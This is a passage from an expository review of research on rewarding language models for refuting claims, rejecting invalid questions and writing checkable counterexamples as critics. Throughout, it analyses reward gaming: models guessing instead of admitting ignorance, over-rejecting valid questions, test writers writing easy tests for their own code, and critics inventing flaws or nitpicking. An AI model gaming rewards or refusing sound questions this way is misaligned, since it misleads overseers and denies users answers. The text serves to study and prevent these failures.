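The Poincaré example resembles the training problems in *Learning to Disprove*, except that people dropped the condition by accident. A prover trained to find what goes wrong without a condition should be good at finding such omissions. Nobody has yet tested this by running that paper's trained models on Formal Conjectures.

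Moalla and colleagues also list other kinds of errors. Two problems about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable, used a definition that counts connections, while the source counts points. A problem about the areas of triangles allowed negative areas and triangles with repeated corners. Even a proof of that formal statement would not settle the intended problem, so searching only for disproofs would miss some misformalizations.

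Some statements also leave a gap for the prover to fill in. In one, the gap stands for the largest possible number of "mutually unbiased bases", a concept from quantum theory, in six dimensions. A prover could make the statement trivially true by defining the answer as whatever the largest number is. It could also enter an absurd number and refute that. Both results would pass Lean's check without helping to answer the question, so Moalla and colleagues didn't count them. They filled the gap with the conjectured answer, three.

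A disproof therefore often leads to a corrected formal statement. Two of the eight results came from graph conjectures whose formal versions used the wrong quantities, and h1 proved both after Moalla and colleagues corrected them. A person still has to compare the disproof with the original conjecture, because a Lean disproof could mean that the conjecture is false or only that someone copied it incorrectly. A very short disproof of a famous conjecture should arouse suspicion, although it can be genuine, as the Jacobian conjecture shows.

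### An instructed rule or a trained habit

Adding a rule like the one in h1 takes far fewer resources than training. Developers can apply it to a new model on the day of its release, change the standard of evidence by editing a sentence, and avoid the risk that training on disproofs will damage other skills. But the rule works only while it is in the prompt, and it only permits the model to attempt a disproof under certain conditions, so a model could follow it perfectly without ever looking for a counterexample.

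Searching for both a proof and a disproof of every statement guarantees an attempt to disprove it, but half of the attempts on a true statement then go to disproving it, so the split needs some thought. A model trained to test its own claims could in principle do better by trying a few likely counterexamples first and continuing only if the statement looked doubtful, but AlphaProof couldn't learn this judgment from its training.

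A modest change to the training might encourage a prover to attempt disproofs. The program could give it a mixture of true and false statements, let it choose whether to prove or disprove each one, and reward any proof or disproof that Lean accepts within a fixed budget. A prover that never tried to disprove anything would score zero on the false statements, and one that spent too long looking for counterexamples would prove fewer of the true ones. The mixture would need enough false statements to make disproof worth trying.

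Developers could also train a model to follow the rule without being told to, with the method that Jhaveri and colleagues used on the number game. They would collect h1's work under its instructions, delete the passage about disproof from the prompts, and fine-tune a model on the result. They would need to include successful proofs of true theorems as well as disproofs, so that the model also learned when not to switch.

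Either method would need a test in which the prompt asks only for a proof, some of the statements are false, and the checker accepts disproofs. Comparing the model before and after training would show how many more false statements it refuted without being told to try, and how many true theorems it could no longer prove. The false statements should include some with a single missing condition, like the Poincaré example, because a model might learn to spot crude mistranslations without learning to question a claim that looks right.

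## Rewarding a model for rejecting invalid questions

Most questions that people ask a reasoning model are in ordinary language and call for an answer, so Lean can't check them. They can still contain a false claim, because asking for the answer implies that exactly one exists. If a question's conditions contradict each other or omit something essential, that claim is false and the question is invalid. Rewarding a model for rejecting invalid questions therefore also trains it to challenge claims, without a proof checker.

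### How a reward for answers discourages rejection

A reward for matching a stored answer gives a model little reason to question whether a problem is valid, and it also discourages admitting ignorance. A guess with any chance of matching earns more on average than "I don't know", which always earns 0, so the model gradually stops refusing to answer.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how often four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters refused to answer a set of unanswerable word problems before and after reinforcement finetuning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% after training. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

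In one of the paper's examples, the original problem is valid. Someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7, and the list must have run from 1 to 69. In the unanswerable version, the numbers are still consecutive but no longer have to start at 1. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Erasing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 does give the right average, but so does erasing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69, which disproves the claim that the question has only one answer. The model stopped after finding one case that worked, much as Wason's students did.

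### Adding unanswerable problems

To counter the effect, Shi and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to make answerable competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. They replaced 10% of the training problems with these and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them. On answerable problems, "I don't know" still earned 0, the same as a wrong answer. The table shows results in percent, first for ordinary training and then for training that included the unanswerable problems.

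| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unanswerable questions refused* | | | | |
| Altered competition problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| Word problems | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| Factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
| *Sound problems solved* | | | | |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
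| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Minerva (undergraduate problems) | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| AMC23 (competition problems) | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

Three of the models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly learned to refuse mathematical ones. It was capable of learning to do so, since its average refusal rate rose to about 90% when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes gives, and this model may have refused too rarely at first to be rewarded often for refusing.

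Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as "minimal", and each model did lose only 2 to 4 points on average over the five sets of sound problems. On AMC23, however, the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points, which is three or four of its 40 problems. Each score is an average of eight runs, and random variation in the sampled answers gives the difference between two scores a standard error of at most 4 points. Three losses of this size are hard to dismiss as luck, but the same models lost only 1 or 2 points on OlympiadBench, which has 674 hard problems.

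It is also unclear whether refusals caused the losses. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost the most on AMC23 even though it almost never refused a mathematical question. Its loss may reflect chance differences between training runs or the smaller number of sound training problems. "Minimal" fairly describes the average loss but is too strong a claim for hard competition problems. Larger shares of unanswerable problems clearly reduced accuracy. When half the training set was unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on sound problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

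Some of the training labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged 87% of o3-mini's alterations correct. If an altered problem was still answerable, training would have rewarded the model for rejecting a valid question.

Refusals on factual questions rose even though the training used only mathematics. But the factual test, like REFUTE, had no valid questions, so it can't measure how often the model wrongly rejects them.

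### When rejecting a question pays

A model that can't solve a problem may gain by calling it invalid. Suppose that a correct answer or a correct rejection earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and rejecting a valid question costs a penalty *L*. Let *q* be the chance that the question is invalid, and *a* the model's chance of answering correctly if it is valid. Answering then earns (1 − *q*)*a* on average, and rejecting earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*. Rejecting pays better when

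*q* − (1 − *q*)*L* > (1 − *q*)*a*.

Moving the penalty to the right and dividing by 1 − *q* gives *q*/(1 − *q*) > *a* + *L*. In other words, the odds that the question is invalid must exceed the model's accuracy plus the penalty. As a probability, the condition is

*q* > (*a* + *L*)/(1 + *a* + *L*).

| Accuracy if the question is valid (*a*) | Threshold with no penalty | With *L* = 0.5 | With *L* = 1 |
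|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% | 34% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 41% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 58% | 66% |

The hallucination-tax experiments had no penalty for rejecting a sound question. Under that reward, a model that solves one in five problems of a given kind gains by rejecting any that is more than 17% likely to be invalid, so most of the questions it rejects could be sound. A penalty of 0.5 raises the threshold to 41%. It also narrows the gap between the thresholds for easy and hard problems, though no fixed penalty closes it entirely.

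Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, derived the same rule to justify a penalty of 0.5. The rule treats the model as if it knew *q* and *a* and always chose the better-rewarded response, which training achieves only roughly. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, provide a direct test by training a 3-billion-parameter model with three different penalties for answering "I don't know" to a valid question. The table shows percentages.

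| Penalty | Valid questions answered correctly | Valid questions refused | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

As the rule predicts, the model refused far more valid questions when there was no penalty. Adding a penalty of 0.5 recovered 11 points of accuracy but made the model miss more unanswerable questions. Doubling the penalty changed little. The model also became better at telling valid questions from unanswerable ones. Before any of this training, it refused 19% of the valid questions and only 9% of the unanswerable ones.

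The penalty works only if the training set contains invalid questions, because if *q* is zero for every training question, rejecting a question can only lower the reward. When Peng and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on solvable problems alone, adding the penalty reduced the share of unsolvable test problems it detected from 69% to 4%.

The model could also respond "beyond my capabilities" to problems it found too hard. This response earned a positive reward when the model's current success rate was below a target and a negative one when it was above, so a stuck model had less reason to call the problem unsolvable. With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter model detected 88% of unsolvable problems, up from 39%, and solved 69% of solvable ones, up from 43%. However, most of the test used the same kinds of puzzle as the training set. Detection reached only 40% on altered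 AIME competition problems and 16% on a sliding-tile puzzle that was not in the training set.

Another experiment tested whether this kind of reward calculation predicts when a model stops answering. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" only when λ is below *p*/(1 − *p*). The model started at 70% accuracy, so it should have stopped answering at penalties above about 2.3. It was still answering at a penalty of about 3 but had mostly stopped at about 9. The predicted threshold was roughly right but somewhat low, probably because the model's accuracy can improve during training.

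### Screening a model's own questions

Over-rejection does less harm when a model is screening training questions, because it can always generate more. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one copy of a model, the questioner, writes mathematics problems and another, the solver, learns from them. There is no answer key, so the solver attempts each problem several times and its most common answer counts as correct. The questioner gets the highest reward when about half of the attempts give that answer, which is supposed to indicate that the problem is usefully difficult.

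An ambiguous problem can split the answers in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 200 problems from each round of R-Zero, an earlier system of this kind, and the share it rated valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero trained the solver only on problems with an intermediate level of agreement, and this filter lowered the valid share in the fifth round further, to about 28%.

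To test whether the invalid problems harmed training, the researchers trained one solver on 1,273 problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. Across seven mathematics tests, the solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9%, while the other averaged 46.5%, barely above the untrained model's 46.2%. But the repaired set also had more valid problems to learn from. Training a solver on only the 766 problems that were valid from the start would show how much of the difference came from harm done by the invalid ones.

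R-Quest first trains the solver to answer valid questions and return INVALID for the rest, with a penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a valid question. The solver's prompt includes instructions to look for flaws and not to return INVALID just because a problem is hard. The solver then screens the questioner's problems, and the questioner loses reward when most of the solver's verdicts are INVALID.

The mix of training questions partly undermines the penalty. Of the 1,943 questions, 1,141 were invalid, so the odds that a random question is invalid are 1.42 to 1. By the threshold rule, a model that couldn't tell valid questions from invalid ones would get the most reward by rejecting every question, unless it could solve more than 92% of the valid ones.

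R-Quest's solver learned to tell valid questions from invalid ones, but it rejected too many valid ones. After ten rounds, it rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set. The average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions was 73%, so it must also have rejected about 40% of the valid ones. That would be unacceptable in a model that answers users' questions, but the solver was good enough as a filter, and from the fourth round on, at least 94% of the questioner's problems were valid.

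After the initial validity training, the average mathematics score rose from 46.2% to 47.1% for the main model, Qwen3-4B, and from 24.9% to 25.2% for a second model. But these averages are weak evidence against over-rejection, because R-Quest uses different prompts for judging validity and for ordinary problem solving. A model could reject many sound questions under the validity prompt and still answer them normally under the problem-solving prompt.

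By the tenth round, R-Quest averaged 51.9% and R-Zero 34.6%, a lead of 17 points. Two-thirds of this lead comes from R-Zero falling below the untrained model. Unlike R-Zero, R-Quest also uses an untrained copy of the model to compare each new problem with eight others and reject it if it repeats one of them. The table shows the effect of each change separately, using each version's best average.

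| Version | Best mathematics average (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.2 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 |
| With the repetition check only | 50.3 |
| With the validity check only | 51.0 |
| R-Quest, with both | 51.6 |

The validity check adds 1.9 points by itself and the repetition check adds 1.2. These differences are small, but over ten rounds the validity check mattered more. Performance collapsed in the later rounds without it, but declined only mildly without the repetition check and stayed above the untrained model's. The validity judge also needed continued training. When the researchers froze it after the initial training, the best average was 49.9%, slightly below the version with no validity check.

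### Asking for what is missing

When a question lacks a condition, the most useful response is often to ask for it. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, give the example of a ten-problem contest in which each correct answer adds points and each wrong one subtracts them. Olivia attempts every problem and scores 29, and the question is how many she got right. The original version gave 5 points for a correct answer and took away 2 for a wrong one, so the answer was seven.

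Even without those values, a model can give a conditional answer. For example, if a correct answer adds *x* points and a wrong one subtracts *y*, Olivia got (29 + 10*y*)/(*x* + *y*) right. The training method, ACA-RL, ranks a conditional answer between asking for the values and simply abstaining. A language model sorts each response into one of five categories, and the category determines both the reward in training and the score on the paper's test of 274 questions.

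| Response | Reward in training | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing condition | 1.0 | 100 |
| Answers in terms of the unknown | 0.6 | 75 |
| Abstains | 0.3 | 50 |
| States an assumption and answers | −0.3 | 25 |
| Makes up the condition without saying so | −1.0 | 0 |

About 30% of the training questions had a missing condition. Tong and colleagues compared ACA-RL with a reward for answers alone and with one that gave credit for "I don't know" on the same incomplete questions. The last three columns show the percentage of sound problems solved.

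| Model and reward | Missing-condition score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answers only | 8.7 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 64.6 |
| ...with "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0 | 92.4 | 63.3 |
| ...with ACA-RL | 51.7 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, answers only | 5.3 | 94.8 | 93.6 | 69.2 |
| ...with "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 67.3 |
| ...with ACA-RL | 57.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 69.6 |

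A model that always abstained would score 50 in the first column, so the smaller model's 51.7 with ACA-RL is less impressive than it looks next to 8.7. The larger model's 57.2 is better evidence that training produced more than refusals. ACA-RL also had an advantage over the "I don't know" reward because the test ranked responses the same way ACA-RL's training did.

The largest losses on sound problems were on GSM8K, the easiest set, even though the threshold rule implies that a model should be least inclined to reject problems it can solve. A model trained to look for missing conditions may start to question the ordinary assumptions that everyday word problems leave unstated. In a shorter experiment with Qwen3-8B, raising the share of incomplete questions from 30% to 50% increased the missing-condition score from 44 to 53 but lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 90% to 82% and on AIME from 61%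 to 53%.

The penalty for made-up conditions also makes rejection more attractive. If asking about a valid question earns zero reward, a penalty of 1 for answering an invalid one halves the odds of invalidity above which asking has the higher expected reward. For a problem the model solves one time in five, the threshold drops from a 17% chance that the question is invalid to a 9% chance. A developer who penalizes answers to invalid questions therefore has more reason to penalize asking about valid ones too.

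In the paper, the smaller model trained on answers alone could evidently recognize many unanswerable questions but seldom said so unless told to. It scored only 8.8 on a set of unanswerable word problems, so it can have abstained, asked or answered conditionally at most 18% of the time. For a separate count, Tong and colleagues added a line telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, and it got credit on 74% of the questions. The models in the hallucination-tax experiments rarely refused even with that line. The difference may come from the earlier fine-tuning that Tong and colleagues gave their model.

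### Abstaining is weaker than refuting

"I don't know" can be an honest response to a sound question or an invalid one, and it gives the reader nothing to check. To refute an incomplete question, a model would have to show that the question's conditions allow more than one answer. In the contest problem, Olivia got seven right if the points are 5 and 2, but nine right if they are 4 and 7. Anyone can check these two cases, which together prove that the question has no single answer.

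Refuting a contradictory question can take as much work as solving a sound one. In an altered AIME problem from Peng and colleagues, *N* is the largest four-digit number for which changing any one digit to 1 gives a multiple of 7. The altered version adds that *N* must leave the same remainder when divided by 7 as the sum of its first digit and the number formed by its last three digits. DeepSeek-V3.2 worked out that the first condition forces *N* to be 5694, which leaves remainder 3. But 5 + 694 is 699, which leaves remainder 6, so the question has no answer. A model could also have rejected the question by guessing that it was flawed, without finding the contradiction.

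Liang and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 0.3 for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for also correctly identifying what was wrong with it. Reinforcement learning alone produced a model that refused 65% of unanswerable questions but identified the flaw in only 8.5%. When the model was first fine-tuned on worked examples, it refused 68% and identified the flaw in 55%. The examples mattered more than the extra reward, because without that reward the fine-tuned model still identified the flaw in 50%. A second language model graded the explanations against a reference, so even a correct explanation was not a refutation that a program could check.

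Models also sometimes detect a flaw but answer anyway, as with some of the false geometry theorems in *BrokenMath*. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on questions with missing premises. After training, its reasoning identified the problem in 78% of such questions, but it abstained on only 64%. Their remedy is a rule that the model labels each question answerable or unanswerable before solving it, and stops if it is unanswerable. With this rule, the model abstained almost every time it had detected a gap. But a model that must decide first could easily miss a contradiction that appears only after most of the work is done, like the one in the AIME problem.

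Some evidence suggests that similar incentives govern when models abstain and when they attempt refutations. Bottman and Oblomkov found that the same kind of reward calculation roughly predicted when a model would stop answering GSM8K problems and when it would stop offering counterexamples to faulty programs. This doesn't show that training one behavior improves the other, and none of the studies that trained models to reject invalid questions reports whether those models became better at disproving false theorems or more likely to try.

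A reward for rejecting invalid questions could require evidence with each rejection. To reject a question as incomplete, the model would have to supply two cases that meet all the stated conditions but give different answers. For many mathematical questions, a short program could check these cases. The model could not earn the reward by rejecting a valid question that was merely too hard, because a valid question has no such pair of cases.

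## Rewarding critics for counterexamples that can be checked

A critic is a model that looks for faults in answers, either its own or another model's. A critic rewarded for every complaint will learn to complain even about correct answers, so the reward should depend on whether the complaint is right. This is easiest in programming, where the critic can write a test and a computer can run it.

### What a good test has to do

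The critic usually writes unit tests, so it has to supply the expected output as well as the input. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that takes a list of numbers and a target, and returns every distinct triple from the list that adds up to the target. One model's version doesn't skip repeated values, so given the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a target of 0, it returns (−2, 1, 1) more than once. The table shows four possible tests of this function, all with a target of 0.

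| Test | List | Expected result | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | (−2, 1, 1), once | passes | fails |
| Too weak | −1, 0, 1 | (−1, 0, 1) | passes | passes |
| Wrong | 0, 0, 0 | no triples | fails | fails |
| Vacuous | any | anything at all | passes | passes |

Only the useful test makes the faulty program fail and lets the correct program pass. A critic rewarded just for making the faulty program fail would earn as much for the wrong test as for the useful one, and a critic rewarded just for tests that the correct program passes could earn its reward with vacuous tests. The weak test would catch a program that always returns an empty list, but it takes a second faulty program to show this.

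### CURE

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) built both conditions into a method called CURE in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. One model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each training problem. A program counts as correct if it passes all the trusted tests that come with the problem. If every correct program passes a generated test, the test earns a point for each wrong program that fails it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses a point for each wrong program that passes it.

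Suppose six of the programs are correct and ten are wrong. A useful test that seven of the wrong programs fail earns 7 points. A vacuous test earns nothing, and so does a wrong test that every program fails. The worst kind of test expects the faulty output, such as the repeated triple, and loses 7 points if seven wrong programs pass it.

The reward reflects how the tests will be used. After training, the model writes several programs and picks the one that passes most of its own tests. Let *u* be the share of tests that are right, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong one. A correct program passes all the right tests and none of the wrong ones, so it passes a share *u*. A wrong program passes *ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*. The difference is

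μ = *u*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *u*)*b*.

If μ is positive and the tests are independent, a large enough set of tests will almost always favor the correct program. Tests can help even when most of them are wrong. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.15, μ is about 0.05 when 27% of the tests are right and 0.30 when 60% are. But the number of tests needed grows roughly as 1/μ², so about 30 times as many are needed when only 27% are right.

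The table gives averages over five sets of programming problems, in percent, before and after training. Qwen3-4B is the only one of the three models that reasons at length before answering.

| Model | Tests that are right | Programs correct on the first attempt | Correct when picking from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 → 60 | 30 → 35 | 37 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 → 83 | 36 → 42 | 45 → 54 |
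| Qwen3-4B | 52 → 79 | 63 → 65 | 69 → 71 |

The tests improved far more than the programs, and the reasoning model's programs hardly improved. Learning to write tests may not explain all of the programs' improvement, because CURE also rewards programs for passing the trusted tests, as ordinary training does.

Both conditions mattered. When the researchers rewarded tests only for passing the correct programs, wrong programs passed 42% of the right tests and 15% of the wrong ones. With the full reward, these rates were 37% and 9%.

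### Counterexamples to a particular program

CURE's test writer is given only the problem. A critic that is also given the program can target its weak points, but a small model rarely succeeds at first, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, a test earns a reward if a reference solution passes it. In the second, which begins once about three-quarters of the tests are correct, a wrong program that the model recently wrote must also fail the test.

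A 7-billion-parameter model trained in these two stages solved 37% of the problems in LiveCodeBench on the first attempt, up from 29%. Using its own tests to choose among 32 programs raised this to 49%. For comparison, the same model fine-tuned on correct programs and verified counterexamples from a larger model solved 32% on the first attempt and 45% with its own tests. The two-stage model's practice on its own current mistakes may explain the difference, but it also had reinforcement learning on the programming problems themselves.

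A model that can read its own program while writing the test for it has an incentive to write an easy test that the program will pass. Self-play methods usually prevent this by hiding the program from the test writer. Code-A1 instead trains two models. The programmer gets more reward when its programs pass, and the test writer gets half its reward for valid tests and half for tests that are hard to pass. Code-A1 checks the tests against a reference solution and corrects any wrong expected outputs before they affect the programmer's reward.

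The table shows the average share of programs that were correct on three benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 60.8 | 68.4 |
| With the dataset's own tests | 56.2 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| One model in both roles, program hidden | 55.9 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Code-A1 | 57.0 | 66.2 | 70.7 |

Most of the gain comes from reinforcement learning with any reasonable tests. Code-A1 improves on training with the dataset's own tests by about a point at most. Letting the test writer read the program seems to help, because the 1.5B model's average fell from 57.0% to 55.0% when the researchers hid it. None of these comparisons measures how much collusion would occur if one model played both roles and could see the program while writing tests.

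The balance between validity and difficulty matters more for the quality of the tests. To measure this quality, the researchers multiplied the share of correct tests by the share of deliberately introduced bugs that the tests caught. For the 1.5B model, this score rose from 3.6% to 7.1% when validity and difficulty had equal weight. It was 3.9% when only difficulty counted, and when only validity counted, the model drifted toward trivial tests.

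### When wrong tests do harm

A wrong test can make an agent break working code. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. One agent writes a test from the description of the issue, without seeing any attempted repair. The test must fail on the original code. A second agent then has up to five chances to revise its repair after a failure, but can't change the test. Both agents use the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model.

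| Repair agent | Source of the tests | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | none | 61.2 |
| untrained | untrained Qwen | 57.3 |
| untrained | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 |
| trained | none | 68.3 |
| trained | trained Qwen | 72.6 |

Using the untrained model's tests gave worse results than using no tests. Only 22% of them failed on the original code and passed on the official repair. Training raised this to 62%. The reward also depended on whether a test accepted the correct repairs and rejected the incorrect ones in a set of up to eight. Of the full system's 11-point improvement, about 4 points came from adding the trained model's tests to the trained repair agent, and the rest came from training that agent to make better repairs. The full system also uses more computation, so some of the 4 points may come from the extra attempts.

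These results help explain why agents that write tests without special training often gain little from them. They also show that a critic can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often, since more than a third of the trained model's tests failed to distinguish the original code from the official repair.

### Training without a reference solution

All these methods rely on trusted information. CURE needs no reference solution, but its trusted tests are also a form of supervision, as the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without reference solutions or trusted tests. Their model writes eight programs and eight tests, runs every program on every test, and uses the pattern of passes to guess which programs are correct. The programs it guesses are correct earn a reward. A test earns a reward if one of these programs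 passes it, and a larger reward if slightly altered versions of that program fail it.

With the best of four fixed rules for picking the programs, a 7B model's average on programming problems rose from 34.7% to 39.8%. The other three rules raised it to between 35.1% and 36.3%. A rule that works well at first can become less accurate as the model changes, which Fan and colleagues call selector drift. When they used ten problems with known answers to readjust the rule throughout training, the average reached 42.2%, close to the 43.2% from training with reference solutions and tests for every problem.

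A small amount of trusted information evidently helps a lot. It also reduced false alarms. Under the best fixed rule, the share of correct tests on LiveCodeBench fell from 84% to 75%, even as the tests caught more of the altered programs. With the ten problems, the share was 86%. The part of the reward based on altered programs was also essential. Without it, the programming average was only 35.3%.

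Without a reference, shared mistakes look like correct answers. If most of the eight programs forget to skip repeated values, the useful test in the first table will look wrong. *CoSPlay* (2026), which uses a similar method when answering rather than in training, warns that a test every program fails may have exposed a bug they all share.

### Proofs in ordinary language

An objection to a proof written in ordinary language can't be run as code, so a person or a model has to judge whether the objection is right. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model for each part of this process.

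Mathematicians first scored proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (seriously flawed). A verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians', provided its output followed the required format.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns full reward even if it invented the problem it describes. Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians rate the verifier's criticisms and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a problem could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's proof scores. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier,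 and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. Ratings by mathematicians would be better evidence that the verifier invents fewer problems.

The last step was to train the prover, which had tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. During training, it had to write a proof and then score it by the verifier's standard. The proof's quality, as judged by the verifier, counts for 76% of the reward, and the self-assessment counts for 24%. The table shows the maximum reward in each case.

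| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets some reward for admitting that its proof failed, but much more for finding and fixing the flaw, so it has an incentive to try to refute the proof before submitting it. However, the reward for self-assessment doesn't require much caution. Suppose the prover assigns probability *p* to its proof being perfect and 1 − *p* to its being worthless. In expectation, claiming a perfect score earns 0.24*p* for the self-assessment, and claiming a zero earns 0.24(1 − *p*). The first is larger whenever *p* exceeds one half, so a prover that assigns a 60% probability to its proof being perfect should claim a perfect score. A developer who wants the prover to be more careful would have to penalize false claims of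 success more heavily.

Using a large amount of computation, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to mathematicians who graded its proofs. On problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real flaws in its own work. The paper doesn't compare the model with one trained without the self-assessment reward, so it is unclear how much that reward helped. The model was also told in its prompt to assess its own proofs and that it would be penalized for cheating. The paper doesn't test whether it would criticize its proofs without such a prompt.

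Later papers handle invented flaws in different ways. *ProofVerifier* (2026) rewards only the final verdict and relies on a wide variety of proofs, which leaves the original weakness in place. *LeanPRM* (2026) has the verifier label every step and bases its reward on how many faulty steps it catches and how many sound steps it leaves alone. The correct labels come from proofs that also exist in Lean.

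*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) rewards criticisms that agree with those of experts, then accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. This system scored 82.1 on a measure that combines missed flaws with false alarms, substantially better than GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. Eight checks catch more flaws than one but also raise more false alarms. If each check independently rejected 5% of sound proofs, the eight together would reject 34%.

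### Helping people check answers

A critic can also help a person who can't easily evaluate a whole answer. A reviewer who reads that a program "may mishandle repeated values" still has to study the program. If the critic supplies the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, the reviewer can run the program on it and see that it returns the same triple more than once. The reviewer still needs to know that repeats aren't allowed, but that is much easier to determine than whether the whole program works.

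Experiments with people suggest that even criticism in prose can help. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

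Some models still often invent flaws on some tasks, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it gave philosophical counterexamples, though GPT-6.1 Sol rarely called a true mathematical statement false. Developers therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate for each use.

Such measurements need answers whose flaws are already known. Recchia and colleagues argue that most studies of oversight record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, even though a judge can correctly reject an answer for a bad reason. On flawed answers, a critic that persuades people with false objections would then look as good as one that finds real errors. Their collection therefore includes both correct and flawed solutions in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics, with experts' notes on what is wrong. One part tests whether a model notices when an argument correctly calls a program faulty but misidentifies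 the fault.

In much of this collection, another model compares the critic's objection with the expert's note on a known flaw, so the critic may get no credit for finding a different but genuine error. CounterMath's textbook examples have the same limitation.

### How critics can game the reward

Even a checked counterexample can be a nitpick. Suppose a test for the triple-finding function requires the triples in a particular order, which the instructions never mention. The reference solution happens to use that order, so it passes, but many other programs fail, including correct ones. The test meets both conditions and earns a reward without exposing a real fault. Running it on several correct programs that work in different ways, as CURE and ExecCritic can, makes such a test less likely to be rewarded. In proofs, the equivalent is objecting to an omitted detail that any reader could fill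 in, which is one reason to reward verifiers for not objecting to sound steps.

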